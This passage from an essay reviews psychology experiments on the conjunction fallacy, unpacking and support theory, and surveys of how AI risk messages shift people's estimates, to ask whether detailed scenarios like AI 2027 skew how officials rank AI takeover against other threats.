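A much larger replication supports Kahneman on this point. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested 1,032 people recruited online, using the set-up without extra categories that had favoured Hertwig. On average, participants guessed 10 for bank tellers, 19 for the conjunction worded with plain "and", and 20 for the conjunction with the clearer wording.

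These objections mostly don't apply to the Istanbul experiment. The forecasters picked percentages from a scale, so they are unlikely to have taken "probable" to mean "plausible". The objection about "and" applies in principle, because someone could read "a Russian invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" as either event. Professional forecasters seem unlikely to have read it that way, and the replication found no sign that the ambiguity matters much even in the Linda problem.

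### Payment and discussion

The economists Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) made a more practical objection in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, that people rarely make important decisions alone and with nothing at stake. They gave the Linda problem to 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some students worked alone, while others discussed the problem in pairs or threes before answering individually. Some received $2 for taking part, while others were told that there was a correct answer and that they would earn $4 for giving it.

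| Error rate | Without payment for a correct answer | With $4 for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy has little consequence for economics. Even their unpaid students working alone committed it much less often than the 85% reported in 1983. Payment may have reduced errors partly by hinting to students that the question had a correct answer and wasn't asking for their opinion.

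The result is encouraging for committees, but it depends on the set-up. Every student had both statements side by side, so a single person who spotted the rule could explain it to the others. An Istanbul forecaster could have talked to colleagues for an hour without finding a contradiction, because the form contained only one event. Tversky and Kahneman argued that real decisions are usually like the forecaster's, since a political analyst concentrates on one event and nobody puts a broader or narrower version beside it. Discussing *AI 2027* in a ministry would help as it helped the students if someone asked whether takeover in general could be less likely than takeover by the route in the story. Officials also have no equivalent of the $4 payment for a correct answer, and they may wait decades to find out whether an estimate of AI takeover was any good.

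Professional knowledge does not reliably prevent the fallacy. In the 1983 paper, practising physicians ranked possible symptoms of a woman with a blood clot in her lungs by likelihood. Shortness of breath is typical of that condition and partial paralysis is very unusual. The list included both partial paralysis alone and the two symptoms together. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone. The instructions had told them that a patient could have several symptoms at once, and 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up question had understood this.

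### Added detail as information

In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) go further and argue that the popular answer is usually not a mistake. They start from the fact that people learn from what they hear. Four heads in a row make a coin look suspicious, so people may find four heads followed by two tails easier to accept, although a fair coin produces the longer sequence less often. In the same way, hearing that Linda is a bank teller forces people to revise their picture of her, and hearing that she is also a feminist restores some of it. On this account, people judge how unsurprising an outcome would be. Maguire and colleagues proved that a measure of likelihood based on surprise does not have to obey the conjunction rule.

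They tested the idea on 191 computer science students. One group read a short description of Linda. The other group read that programmers had searched a social media database for a 31-year-old single woman called Linda with a philosophy degree and an IQ above 130, and that the search had returned one record by chance. In the first group, 64% chose the combination, compared with 39% in the second. Some of those 39% later explained that they had been looking for the best match to a real person.

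The experiment shows that people respond to the idea of a person with a hidden life. The proof, however, is about surprise rather than probability, and anyone who ranks threats by multiplying surprise by harm will get the wrong answer. Betting is the obvious test, because a bet on a combination can never pay out more often than a bet on one of its parts. Maguire and colleagues answer that the test doesn't apply, because people don't bet when the other side may know more than they do. But officials can't decline in the same way, because they are betting whenever they set a budget.

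Part of their argument does apply to the forecasters. Only one of the two groups in Istanbul had learned that two well-known psychologists thought an invasion of Poland worth asking about, and that might justify a slightly higher estimate. Readers of *AI 2027* have a better reason to learn from the story, since its lead author used to work at OpenAI. If a former insider finds a step plausible, that is some evidence for the step. But it is evidence about the author's opinion, and a reader who already knew that opinion should not count it again because the story was well told.

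### How big the effect is now

The conjunction fallacy has held up in repeated tests of the Linda problem, unlike many famous psychology findings that shrank or vanished in larger replications. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* describes it as one of the most influential and widely replicated departures from probability theory. The largest recent test comes from Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, who surveyed 2,058 Americans matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. On a six-point probability scale, one group gave "bank teller" an average of 2.43, and a separate group gave "feminist bank teller" 3.38. The difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions. About three weeks later, the same people gave averages of 2.52 and 3.35.

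Chandrashekar and colleagues found a medium-sized effect of 0.5 standard deviations, but they found no fallacy with a second character, James. He is the son of bohemian parents, has a gift for comedy, dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. Participants guessed on average that 18 of 100 people like him were Republicans and 15 were Republicans who were also artists. One likely reason for the difference is that James seemed less like an artist than Linda seemed like a feminist. The average guess was 36 artists in 100 people like James, against 58 feminists in 100 women like Linda.

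Error rates on conjunction problems depend as much on the question as on the people answering it. Costello and Watts report rates from 10% or less to more than 80%. Errors are most common when one part of the conjunction is unlikely, the other is likely, and the likely part makes the unlikely one easier to believe. In one study Costello and Watts cite, the rate was 85% with one unlikely and one likely part, and 10% when both were unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman said that they had designed their problems to produce errors and that their rates did not show how common such errors are in general.

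The two replications used the Linda problem, not the forecasting questions, so the 3.4-fold gap in Istanbul still rests on data from 115 people in 1982. Studies by Osherson, Bonini and others, in which people bet on one-off future events, provide some support. Costello and Watts report that the fallacy was also frequent in those studies.

### From one added line to a long story

The forecasters read a sentence with one event added to it and probably spent a minute or two answering. There is no simple way to scale up from that to the hundreds of events in *AI 2027*.

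Judging by the error rates, readers are probably most prone to the fallacy when they think AI takeover unlikely but find a race between American and Chinese companies quite believable, because the race is then a likely cause of an unlikely result. A reader who finds the theft of Agent-2 far-fetched has two unlikely events to combine, and should be much less prone to the error. Clashing details also prevent it. Students judged "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half alone, even though being bored by music suited the man described. A long story has more room for persuasive causes but also for a step that makes it implausible, and one-line experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

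These experiments also can't show whether anybody's estimate moved away from the truth, because there is no known probability for a break in relations in 1983 or for AI takeover. The Istanbul result shows that the two groups' answers are incoherent, meaning that they don't fit together under the laws of probability. Correcting this could mean lowering the higher estimate or raising the lower one.

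For an official who ranks risks, the more serious gap is that nobody asked the forecasters who read about Poland how likely a break in diplomatic relations was by any route. They estimated only the chance of an invasion and then a break. A consistent answer to the broader question would have been at least 0.47%, which is 3.4 times the other group's 0.14%. A story that raised the estimated chance of an outcome by that factor would be enough to reverse the invented ranking of takeover and pandemic, which flipped at a factor of 2.5. But they might equally have answered 0.14% without noticing that their two estimates conflicted. In that case the story would have changed their view of Poland but not their view of diplomatic relations.

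## Experiments on imagining events and spelling out causes

Other experiments asked people how likely the outcome itself was, a question the Istanbul experiment left out. In some, people pictured an event and then estimated its likelihood. In others, researchers spelled out the ways it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, and compared the estimates with those of people who had read only a general description.

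### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) describes asking 97 undergraduates, before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. Similarly, students who pictured a college football team having a good season thought it more likely to reach a major bowl game than students who pictured a bad season did.

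Earlier researchers had shown that explaining a made-up outcome makes it seem more likely, and attributed this to the causes people thought up. Carroll suspected that picturing the event was enough, because the event would then come to mind more easily (the availability heuristic). According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, Carroll drew on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's idea that imagining an object and seeing it are similar mental processes, and that both shape what a person expects next.

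Carroll's students all judged who would win, whatever scene they had pictured, so picturing a scene affected their estimates of the outcome and not just of the path to it. Carter won, so the group that rated his chances higher happened to be closer to the truth.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) tested whether imagining also changes what people do. In the laboratory, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think that event more likely to happen to them. The researchers then went door to door in Tempe, Arizona, where cable television was about to arrive. They told some homeowners about its advantages and asked others to imagine enjoying the same advantages at home. When the cable company later came to sell subscriptions, about 47% of those who had imagined having cable signed up, compared with about 20% of those who had only been told about it.

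That is a large difference for a doorstep visit of a few minutes. But people who had pictured themselves watching cable may have wanted it more, regardless of how likely they thought they were to subscribe. Similarly, an official frightened by a story might give a threat more money without thinking the threat any more probable.

Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) found that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. They told students that a disease called hyposcenia-B was spreading on campus. Some read that its symptoms were low energy, muscle aches and headaches, which are easy to picture. Others read about a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver, which are harder to picture. Half of the students only read the description, while the other half imagined having the disease and wrote about how it would feel. Compared with only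 reading, imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while imagining the difficult ones made them think they were less likely to.

This fits Wiener's argument that people neglect dangers they can't picture. If it applies to AI, part of any rise in a reader's risk estimate after a well-written scenario would correct an estimate that was too low because the reader couldn't picture the danger.

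Researchers have since done many tests of the idea that a feeling of ease drives such judgements, mostly using a different task in which people list either a few examples of something or many. Listing many is hard, and people who struggle often conclude that the thing is rarer or less true of them. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined the results of 263 such studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. Felt ease accounted for only a third to a half of it, and they estimated that the tendency to publish successful experiments had exaggerated the effect by up to a third. Carroll's and Sherman's experiments are older than most of these and had small samples, so their results are probably exaggerated to a similar degree.

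The psychologist Derek Koehler proposed another explanation in a 1991 review. To imagine or explain an outcome, people have to treat it as true for a while, and they then notice evidence that fits it and overlook evidence that doesn't. If he is right, the prose matters less, because readers have to accept any scenario's premises to follow it to the end.

### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a system could fail, with the failure at the top and its possible causes on the branches below. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a tree for a car that won't start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

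The researchers then removed three of the named branches for another group. Those branches had received 39% in the full tree, which should have moved to "all other problems" and raised it from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the three remaining named causes, whose combined share rose from 53% to 86%. Removing the other three branches instead produced a similar error, and experienced car mechanics did little better than other people.

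Hirt and Castellan objected in 1988 that some of this shift might be reasonable. If a tree has no battery branch, a person may file a dead battery under the ignition system, and should then judge the ignition branch more likely. This would explain some of the shift but probably not all, because vandalism does not clearly belong under any of the mechanical branches.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some branches, had only small effects, while splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. A long story about a single route mostly adds detail, so it is closer to the change that had small effects in this experiment.

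### Support theory

In 1994 Tversky and Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results. Their main idea, in *Support Theory* (1994), is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability that A is true and not its alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

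Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging. The theory assumes that a vague description usually gets less support than a list of the specific things it covers.

Suppose four equally strong companies are racing to build a new chip, and a judge gives each a support score of 3. If the judge considered the first company's three rivals separately, their combined support would be 9, and the first company's chance would be 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. But the judge lumps the rivals together as "some other company" and gives that phrase a support of 6, which raises the first company's chance to 3/(3 + 6), or 33%. If the judge does the same for each of the four companies, their chances add up to 133%. This pattern is called subadditivity because the parts add up to more than the whole.

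Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. The students gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. But when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. Unnatural causes got 32% as a single category, while the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

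The true shares were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural causes. Unpacking therefore brought the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth, because the first estimate was too low, but made the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate, because it was already too high.

As in Istanbul, people might have taken the question itself as a hint. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had participants use the last digit of their phone number to choose which family size to judge. Participants knew the question was chosen by chance, but their estimates still added up to more than 100%.

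*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) showed that individuals make the error as well as groups. The 115 participants, Stanford students and staff, read about college students who were each majoring in one of four social sciences. For each student, they learned one course the student had taken and estimated the chance of one major. Every participant judged every combination of course and major, in mixed order, so the four chances for each course should have added up to 100%. Only seven participants had totals of 100% or less. Estimates that added up to more than 100% must have been too high overall, whereas in Istanbul nobody could tell which group had erred.

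Totals were highest for courses such as statistics, which suit all four majors. Koehler and colleagues suggest that the stronger the case for the option people are judging, the less they think about the others. In the chip example, suppose that news of a breakthrough doubles the support for each of the four companies to 6. Because each company now looks stronger, the judge counts only a third of its rivals' support instead of two-thirds. That is a third of 18, or 6, so each company's chance is 6/(6 + 6), or 50%. The four chances now total 200%, although the news favoured no company over the others.

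The same could happen with rival accounts of how AI will turn out. A month of striking progress makes an AI takeover, a seizure of power by a few people, and a long period of prosperity all easier to believe. Somebody who judges each outcome separately may raise all three probabilities. But if no two of the outcomes can happen together and they cover nearly every possibility, they can't all become much more likely. The probabilities of threats that can happen together, however, can rightly add up to more than 100%.

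### Doctors and insurance buyers

Experts can also judge a set of possibilities more likely when its members are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) and "none of the above", which got 50%. The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Those three and "none of the above" together got 69%. The second group put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the first, although both had the same case.

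In a second test, the researchers divided 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv into four groups and asked each group to judge one outcome for a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

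Redelmeier and colleagues attribute this result to attention, because each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was considering. Reminding doctors of possible outcomes can't explain it, since no doctor forgets that patients may live for five years. All four estimates were above the rates in the medical literature.

The theory predicts that when there are only two possibilities, estimates should add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay and half judged the chance of death, and the averages were 78% and 21%. This should reassure anyone who asks officials for a probability, because asking whether an event will happen doesn't inflate the answer. The problem arises when one possibility is described specifically and several others are grouped under a vague description.

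A different case tested whether this changes what people do. A woman with lupus who was taking steroids had a fever and a headache. One group of medical students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other read a list that added four more serious conditions, such as an infection in the brain. A brain scan was recommended by 20% of the first group and 32% of the second. Some of the second group may have learned something useful from the list, and the researchers did not say which decision was better for the patient.

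People also make the error when deciding how much to pay for insurance. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a flight. On average, people offered $14.12 for a policy that covered death from terrorism and $12.03 for one that covered death for any reason, although the second policy includes everything in the first. The paper appeared less than five years after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, so terrorism was probably easy to picture. In another question from the study, described by the decision researcher Craig Fox, people offered more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for hospital insurance covering stays "for any reason".

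The purchases were hypothetical, and the terrorism policy was only 17% ahead. Dread may also explain its lead, since people might pay extra to insure against a death that horrifies them even if they know it is rare. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found the same error without any money involved. People often judged "A or B" less likely than one of its parts alone. Their answers fitted a pattern of averaging, in which adding a dull possibility to a striking one lowers the judged likelihood of the pair instead of raising it. If officials judge this way, grouping a dramatic threat with mundane ones in a broad category could lower its rank.

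### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades, ran the test closest to a policymaker's situation. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he tried a method on experts that scenario consultants sell to companies. It is meant to cure overconfidence by having managers "stretch their conceptions of the possible" and write full stories about several different futures. Tetlock's participants estimated the chances of a set of futures, worked through stories of how each could come about, and then estimated again. One set of exercises concerned whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec might have seceded, and another concerned the Japanese economy.

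The economist Bryan Caplan writes in a summary on Econlib (2006) that Tetlock regarded the result as an exception to the book's main finding. In the book, "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and are open to changing their minds, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big theory. Before the exercises, the experts' probabilities added up to roughly 1. Afterwards they added up to well over 1, and the total rose most among the foxes. Foxes could see how each story might come true, so they raised its probability without lowering the others enough. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss stories that clashed with their theory, so the exercises affected them less.

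The exercises also made the foxes' forecasts less accurate, mostly by leading them to give too much probability to dramatic changes that did not happen. Canada, for example, was still one country when the book came out. But Quebec had voted against sovereignty by only about one percentage point in the 1995 referendum, so it wasn't foolish to have given a break-up a high probability.

Tetlock's experts knew their subject and spent longer on the task than anyone in Istanbul did. But they worked through several competing futures, while a reader of *AI 2027* gets one story with two endings. Adding up the probabilities assigned to competing futures reveals the inflation. A reader's estimate for a single story can rise just as much, with no total to check it against.

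### When more detail lowers an estimate

Unpacking doesn't always work as Tversky and Koehler expected. In a master's thesis, Leblanc (1996) suggested alternative diagnoses to novice diagnosticians. According to the theory, this should have lowered their confidence in the first diagnosis, but it didn't. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that people's estimates for a whole set of possibilities sometimes added up to less than 100%, which the original theory doesn't allow when there are only two possibilities.

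In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) ran six studies in which spelling out an event often made it seem less likely, the opposite of the usual effect, especially when people already had the details in mind. They argue that a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. In their account, detail raises the estimate by reminding people of possibilities and lowers it by making the event seem complicated. People who already know the details get only the second effect.

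*AI 2027* may therefore affect newcomers and specialists in opposite directions. A legislator who has never thought about stolen model weights learns of a new possibility, while a civil servant who has read twenty reports on AI security mostly notices how many parts the scenario has.

The amount of detail matters too. *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012) reports that consumers who imagined reasons why a product might fail thought failure more likely than consumers who imagined none, but that beyond a certain point, imagining more reasons lowered the estimate again. Each further reason is harder to think of, and people seem to take that difficulty as evidence that the event is unlikely.

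The choice of details also matters. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking estimates of task duration*, asked people how long a complex job would take after naming some of its steps. Naming unusually long steps raised the estimates and naming unusually short ones lowered them. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found a similar effect on probabilities. People gave lower estimates for death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis "or any other disease" than for death from disease, probably because the examples made them think of rare causes instead of common ones. A takeover scenario built around an odd mechanism could likewise make takeover in general look less likely.

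As with causes of death, whether raising an estimate makes it more accurate depends on how good the first estimate was. Peetz and colleagues (2014), in *Bigger Not Better*, asked people to predict their spending over a week, a weekend or a holiday, and later asked what they had spent. Listing the expected expenses raised the predictions every time. This removed the error where people had been guessing too low, but made the predictions too high where their guesses had been about right.

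### What this does to a list of threats

When one threat on a list is spelled out and the others get a single line each, the detailed one seems more likely by comparison. The doctors' answers give a rough idea of how much. Their estimate for "something else" rose from 50% to 69%, or from odds of 1 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. If a scenario multiplied the odds of an AI takeover by the same amount, the invented 0.1% chance from the earlier ranking would become about 0.22%. The expected toll would rise from 8 million deaths to about 18 million, so takeover would still rank just below an engineered pandemic, at 20 million. But an official who divided a budget between the two in proportion to expected deaths would raise takeover's share from 29% to 47%.

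These figures are a guess, since nobody knows whether an effect measured near 50% carries over to chances of one in a thousand. If somebody also spelled out the ways a pandemic could start, and its odds rose by the same factor, its expected toll would be about 42 million, and the gap between the expected tolls of takeover and a pandemic would be nearly what it was at first. Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. By that advice, an official who has read 70 pages on takeover and one paragraph on pandemics shouldn't rank the two yet.

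Detail can also favor immediate harms over catastrophe. Reports of biased decisions, fraud and misinformation usually come with names, victims and court cases, and a briefing may list each of these harms separately while giving "loss of control" a single line. By the logic of the fault tree, the immediate harms would then gain in the ranking. To know which way an official's ranking leans, someone would have to look at everything the official is given to read, including documents that nobody thinks of as stories.

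## Survey experiments with AI risk messages

The laboratory experiments asked students, doctors and forecasters to judge elections, illnesses and diplomatic crises. In the past few years, researchers have also given people articles, videos, arguments and stories about AI and then asked for their opinions. Some studies asked how likely a catastrophe is, others how worried people are, and a few how AI ranks against other threats. A message could change people's worry about a catastrophe or their estimate of its likelihood without changing where they rank AI.

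### Extinction headlines and immediate harms

The distraction hypothesis is still popular. Lennard (September 2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of AI apocalypse or redemption leads people to ignore data centres and military AI while technology executives get very rich.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, had already tested the hypothesis in three experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were American and the rest British. Except for a control group, which read none, each participant read five headlines with their opening lines about one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's survival, immediate harms such as biased decisions, or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of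 the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

People then rated catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated only "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might be mixing likelihood with impact, so they added separate ratings for "likelihood" (how likely the outcome was within ten years) and "impact" (how significant it would be if it happened).

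The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability for catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Ratings of its capability for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second rise may be due to chance. The gap between the two ratings therefore narrowed by only about 0.1 points. In Study 3, people still rated immediate harms above catastrophes, both in likelihood and in AI's capability to cause them.

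In Study 2, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Relative to the length of the scale, this fall is about two-thirds the size of the rise in Study 1. After correction for the number of tests, its P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Study 3, which had 4,800 participants to Study 2's 3,000, found a change of +0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and without a correction three or four of those would pass the 0.05 test by luck alone. The fall in Study 2 was probably luck too, but it is worth reporting because it is the only direct experimental sign of distraction.

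Rating threats on a scale doesn't make people choose between them, as setting a budget or an agenda does. Hoes and Gilardi also gave people headlines rather than step-by-step stories, so their results can't show the effect of added detail. Their article gives no figure for how much the headlines changed people's ratings of the ten-year likelihood of catastrophe, the rating closest to what an official would need. People's baseline views of AI have also changed since 2024. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), a Chapman University survey found Americans more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism or climate change.

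### Changes in the estimated chance of extinction

Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, surveyed people for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to make existential risks better known. Ten groups of 50 people estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next century, before and after reading a news article or watching a video. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

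The study is also one of the few to have measured ranking. Participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction before and after seeing an article or video. An average of 40% moved AI up their list or added it, with the share ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. But Georgiadis counted people who moved AI down as unaffected, so the 40% is not a net figure. The list also included only causes of extinction, so participants did not have to weigh AI against a recession or a flood. And there was no control group to show how much answers change when people simply answer the same question twice. *AI x-risk in the news* describes later surveys of the same kind, in which an item from the *Economist* raised the median level of concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

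AI Impacts, a research group, found much smaller changes when it polled about 570 Americans. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the survey as "small and scrappy", but unlike the others, it asked each person for an estimate both before and after reading. Participants gave a probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or largely take away its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave a probability again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points, from 24%.

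As a check, the survey included a fake argument. It was headed as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising them. One reader suggested that it lowered people's estimates because it mentioned experts who put the risk at about 5%, well below many people's own answers.

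In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk and 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A briefing that gives both sides might therefore leave an official less worried than before, even if the argument for the risk is good.

The biggest headline figure came from a live discussion. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely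 unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, not exact percentages. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Agreement that AI extinction should be a global priority was 93% before the event and 96% after, so it had little room to rise.

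The survey had no control group, and people who go to an evening talk on AI extinction are unusual. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. About 180 people attended, so the comparison leaves out half of the audience. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper, so people who had just listened to him may have felt they should give a higher number, even anonymously.

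The change in estimates varied with how much people already knew about the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among those who knew a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, but ten people are too few to show that such events make experts less worried. Redden and Frederick's account of detail predicts a similar pattern, since detail tells newcomers about possibilities that specialists already know.

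A randomised experiment with a control group removes some of these doubts. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna's summary of a master's dissertation at Oxford, describes how 1,200 Americans read a fearful article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. The fearful article raised risk ratings the most, and 9% of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", against 2% of the control group. Estimates of how likely an existential catastrophe was within five or ten years followed the same pattern. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used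 only one article per emotion, so something else about the fearful one could explain its effect.

The earlier misranking formula used k, the factor by which a story multiplies the estimated chance of a threat. Dividing the averages after each message by the averages before it gives a rough estimate of k.

| Who judged | Before | After | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans and Dutch people with a news item (Georgiadis) | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.5 |
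| Harvard audience (Kestin and Soares) | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.1 |
| Americans with a short argument (AI Impacts) | 24% | about 25% | 1.05 |

In the invented example, AI takeover replaced an engineered pandemic as the top-ranked risk only when k passed 2.5. None of these messages produced a k close to that. But these participants started with high estimates, and someone who starts at 50% can at most double their estimate. An official who starts at 0.1% could raise theirs by a much larger factor, and nobody has measured k at that level.

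How a researcher asks the question can affect people's answers much more than the message does. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, the median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million, when they answered in the form "1 in X". If an official used those figures for an AI takeover that killed 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 400 million deaths on the first and about 530 on the second. Takeover would rank above the invented pandemic on the higher estimate and below the cyberattack on power grids on the lower one.

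### Vivid stories

Few researchers have compared a vivid account of an AI risk with a dry one. Ward and Noetel, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, did this with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, each with one version about a single victim and another that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. Both versions raised people's concern, but the victim's story raised it more. They attributed the difference to how vivid people found the story. The most effective story was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, the only victim who was invented.

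Ward and Noetel measured participants' concern, not their probability estimates. They also compared one person's death with a statistic about thousands, so they did not hold the outcome fixed. Their study added a victim, whereas *AI 2027* mostly adds causes, such as why OpenBrain hurries and why nobody stops it. They point out that an extinction that hasn't happened has no victim to write about, though the nerve-agent story suggests that an invented victim would work.

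A date is another kind of detail, and an early one does not seem to frighten people more. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable. Support for retraining or a basic income barely changed. The study was about jobs, not extinction, but it gives some reason to doubt that a date like 2027 makes a story more alarming by itself.

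The most elaborate test of stories, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), was not about AI risk. Participants wrote a story, with an AI system's help, in which a disaster reached their own lives. In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 Americans, the main group wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In another experiment with 894 people, the main group wrote about an ordinary day during a cyberattack on satellites. The system drafted an opening from facts participants had given about themselves and, whenever they paused, suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

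Each experiment had two comparison groups. The first read a story by experts on the same subject, so comparing it with the main group shows what writing about one's own life adds to reading about somebody else's. The second used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, so that comparison separates the effect of the subject from the effort and novelty of writing with an AI. The table gives the main group's lead over each comparison group in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread.

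| What the researchers measured | Lead over the expert story | Lead over unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding feels close to my life | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack feels close to my life | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The stories made satellites and science funding feel closer by almost the same amount. Compared with the expert stories, though, they moved policy support over three times as far for satellites as for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firm opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. In the science-funding experiment, the effect on support came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. AI has had a great deal of news coverage by late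 2026, so a scenario may now change fewer minds than in 2023, at least among people who follow the news.

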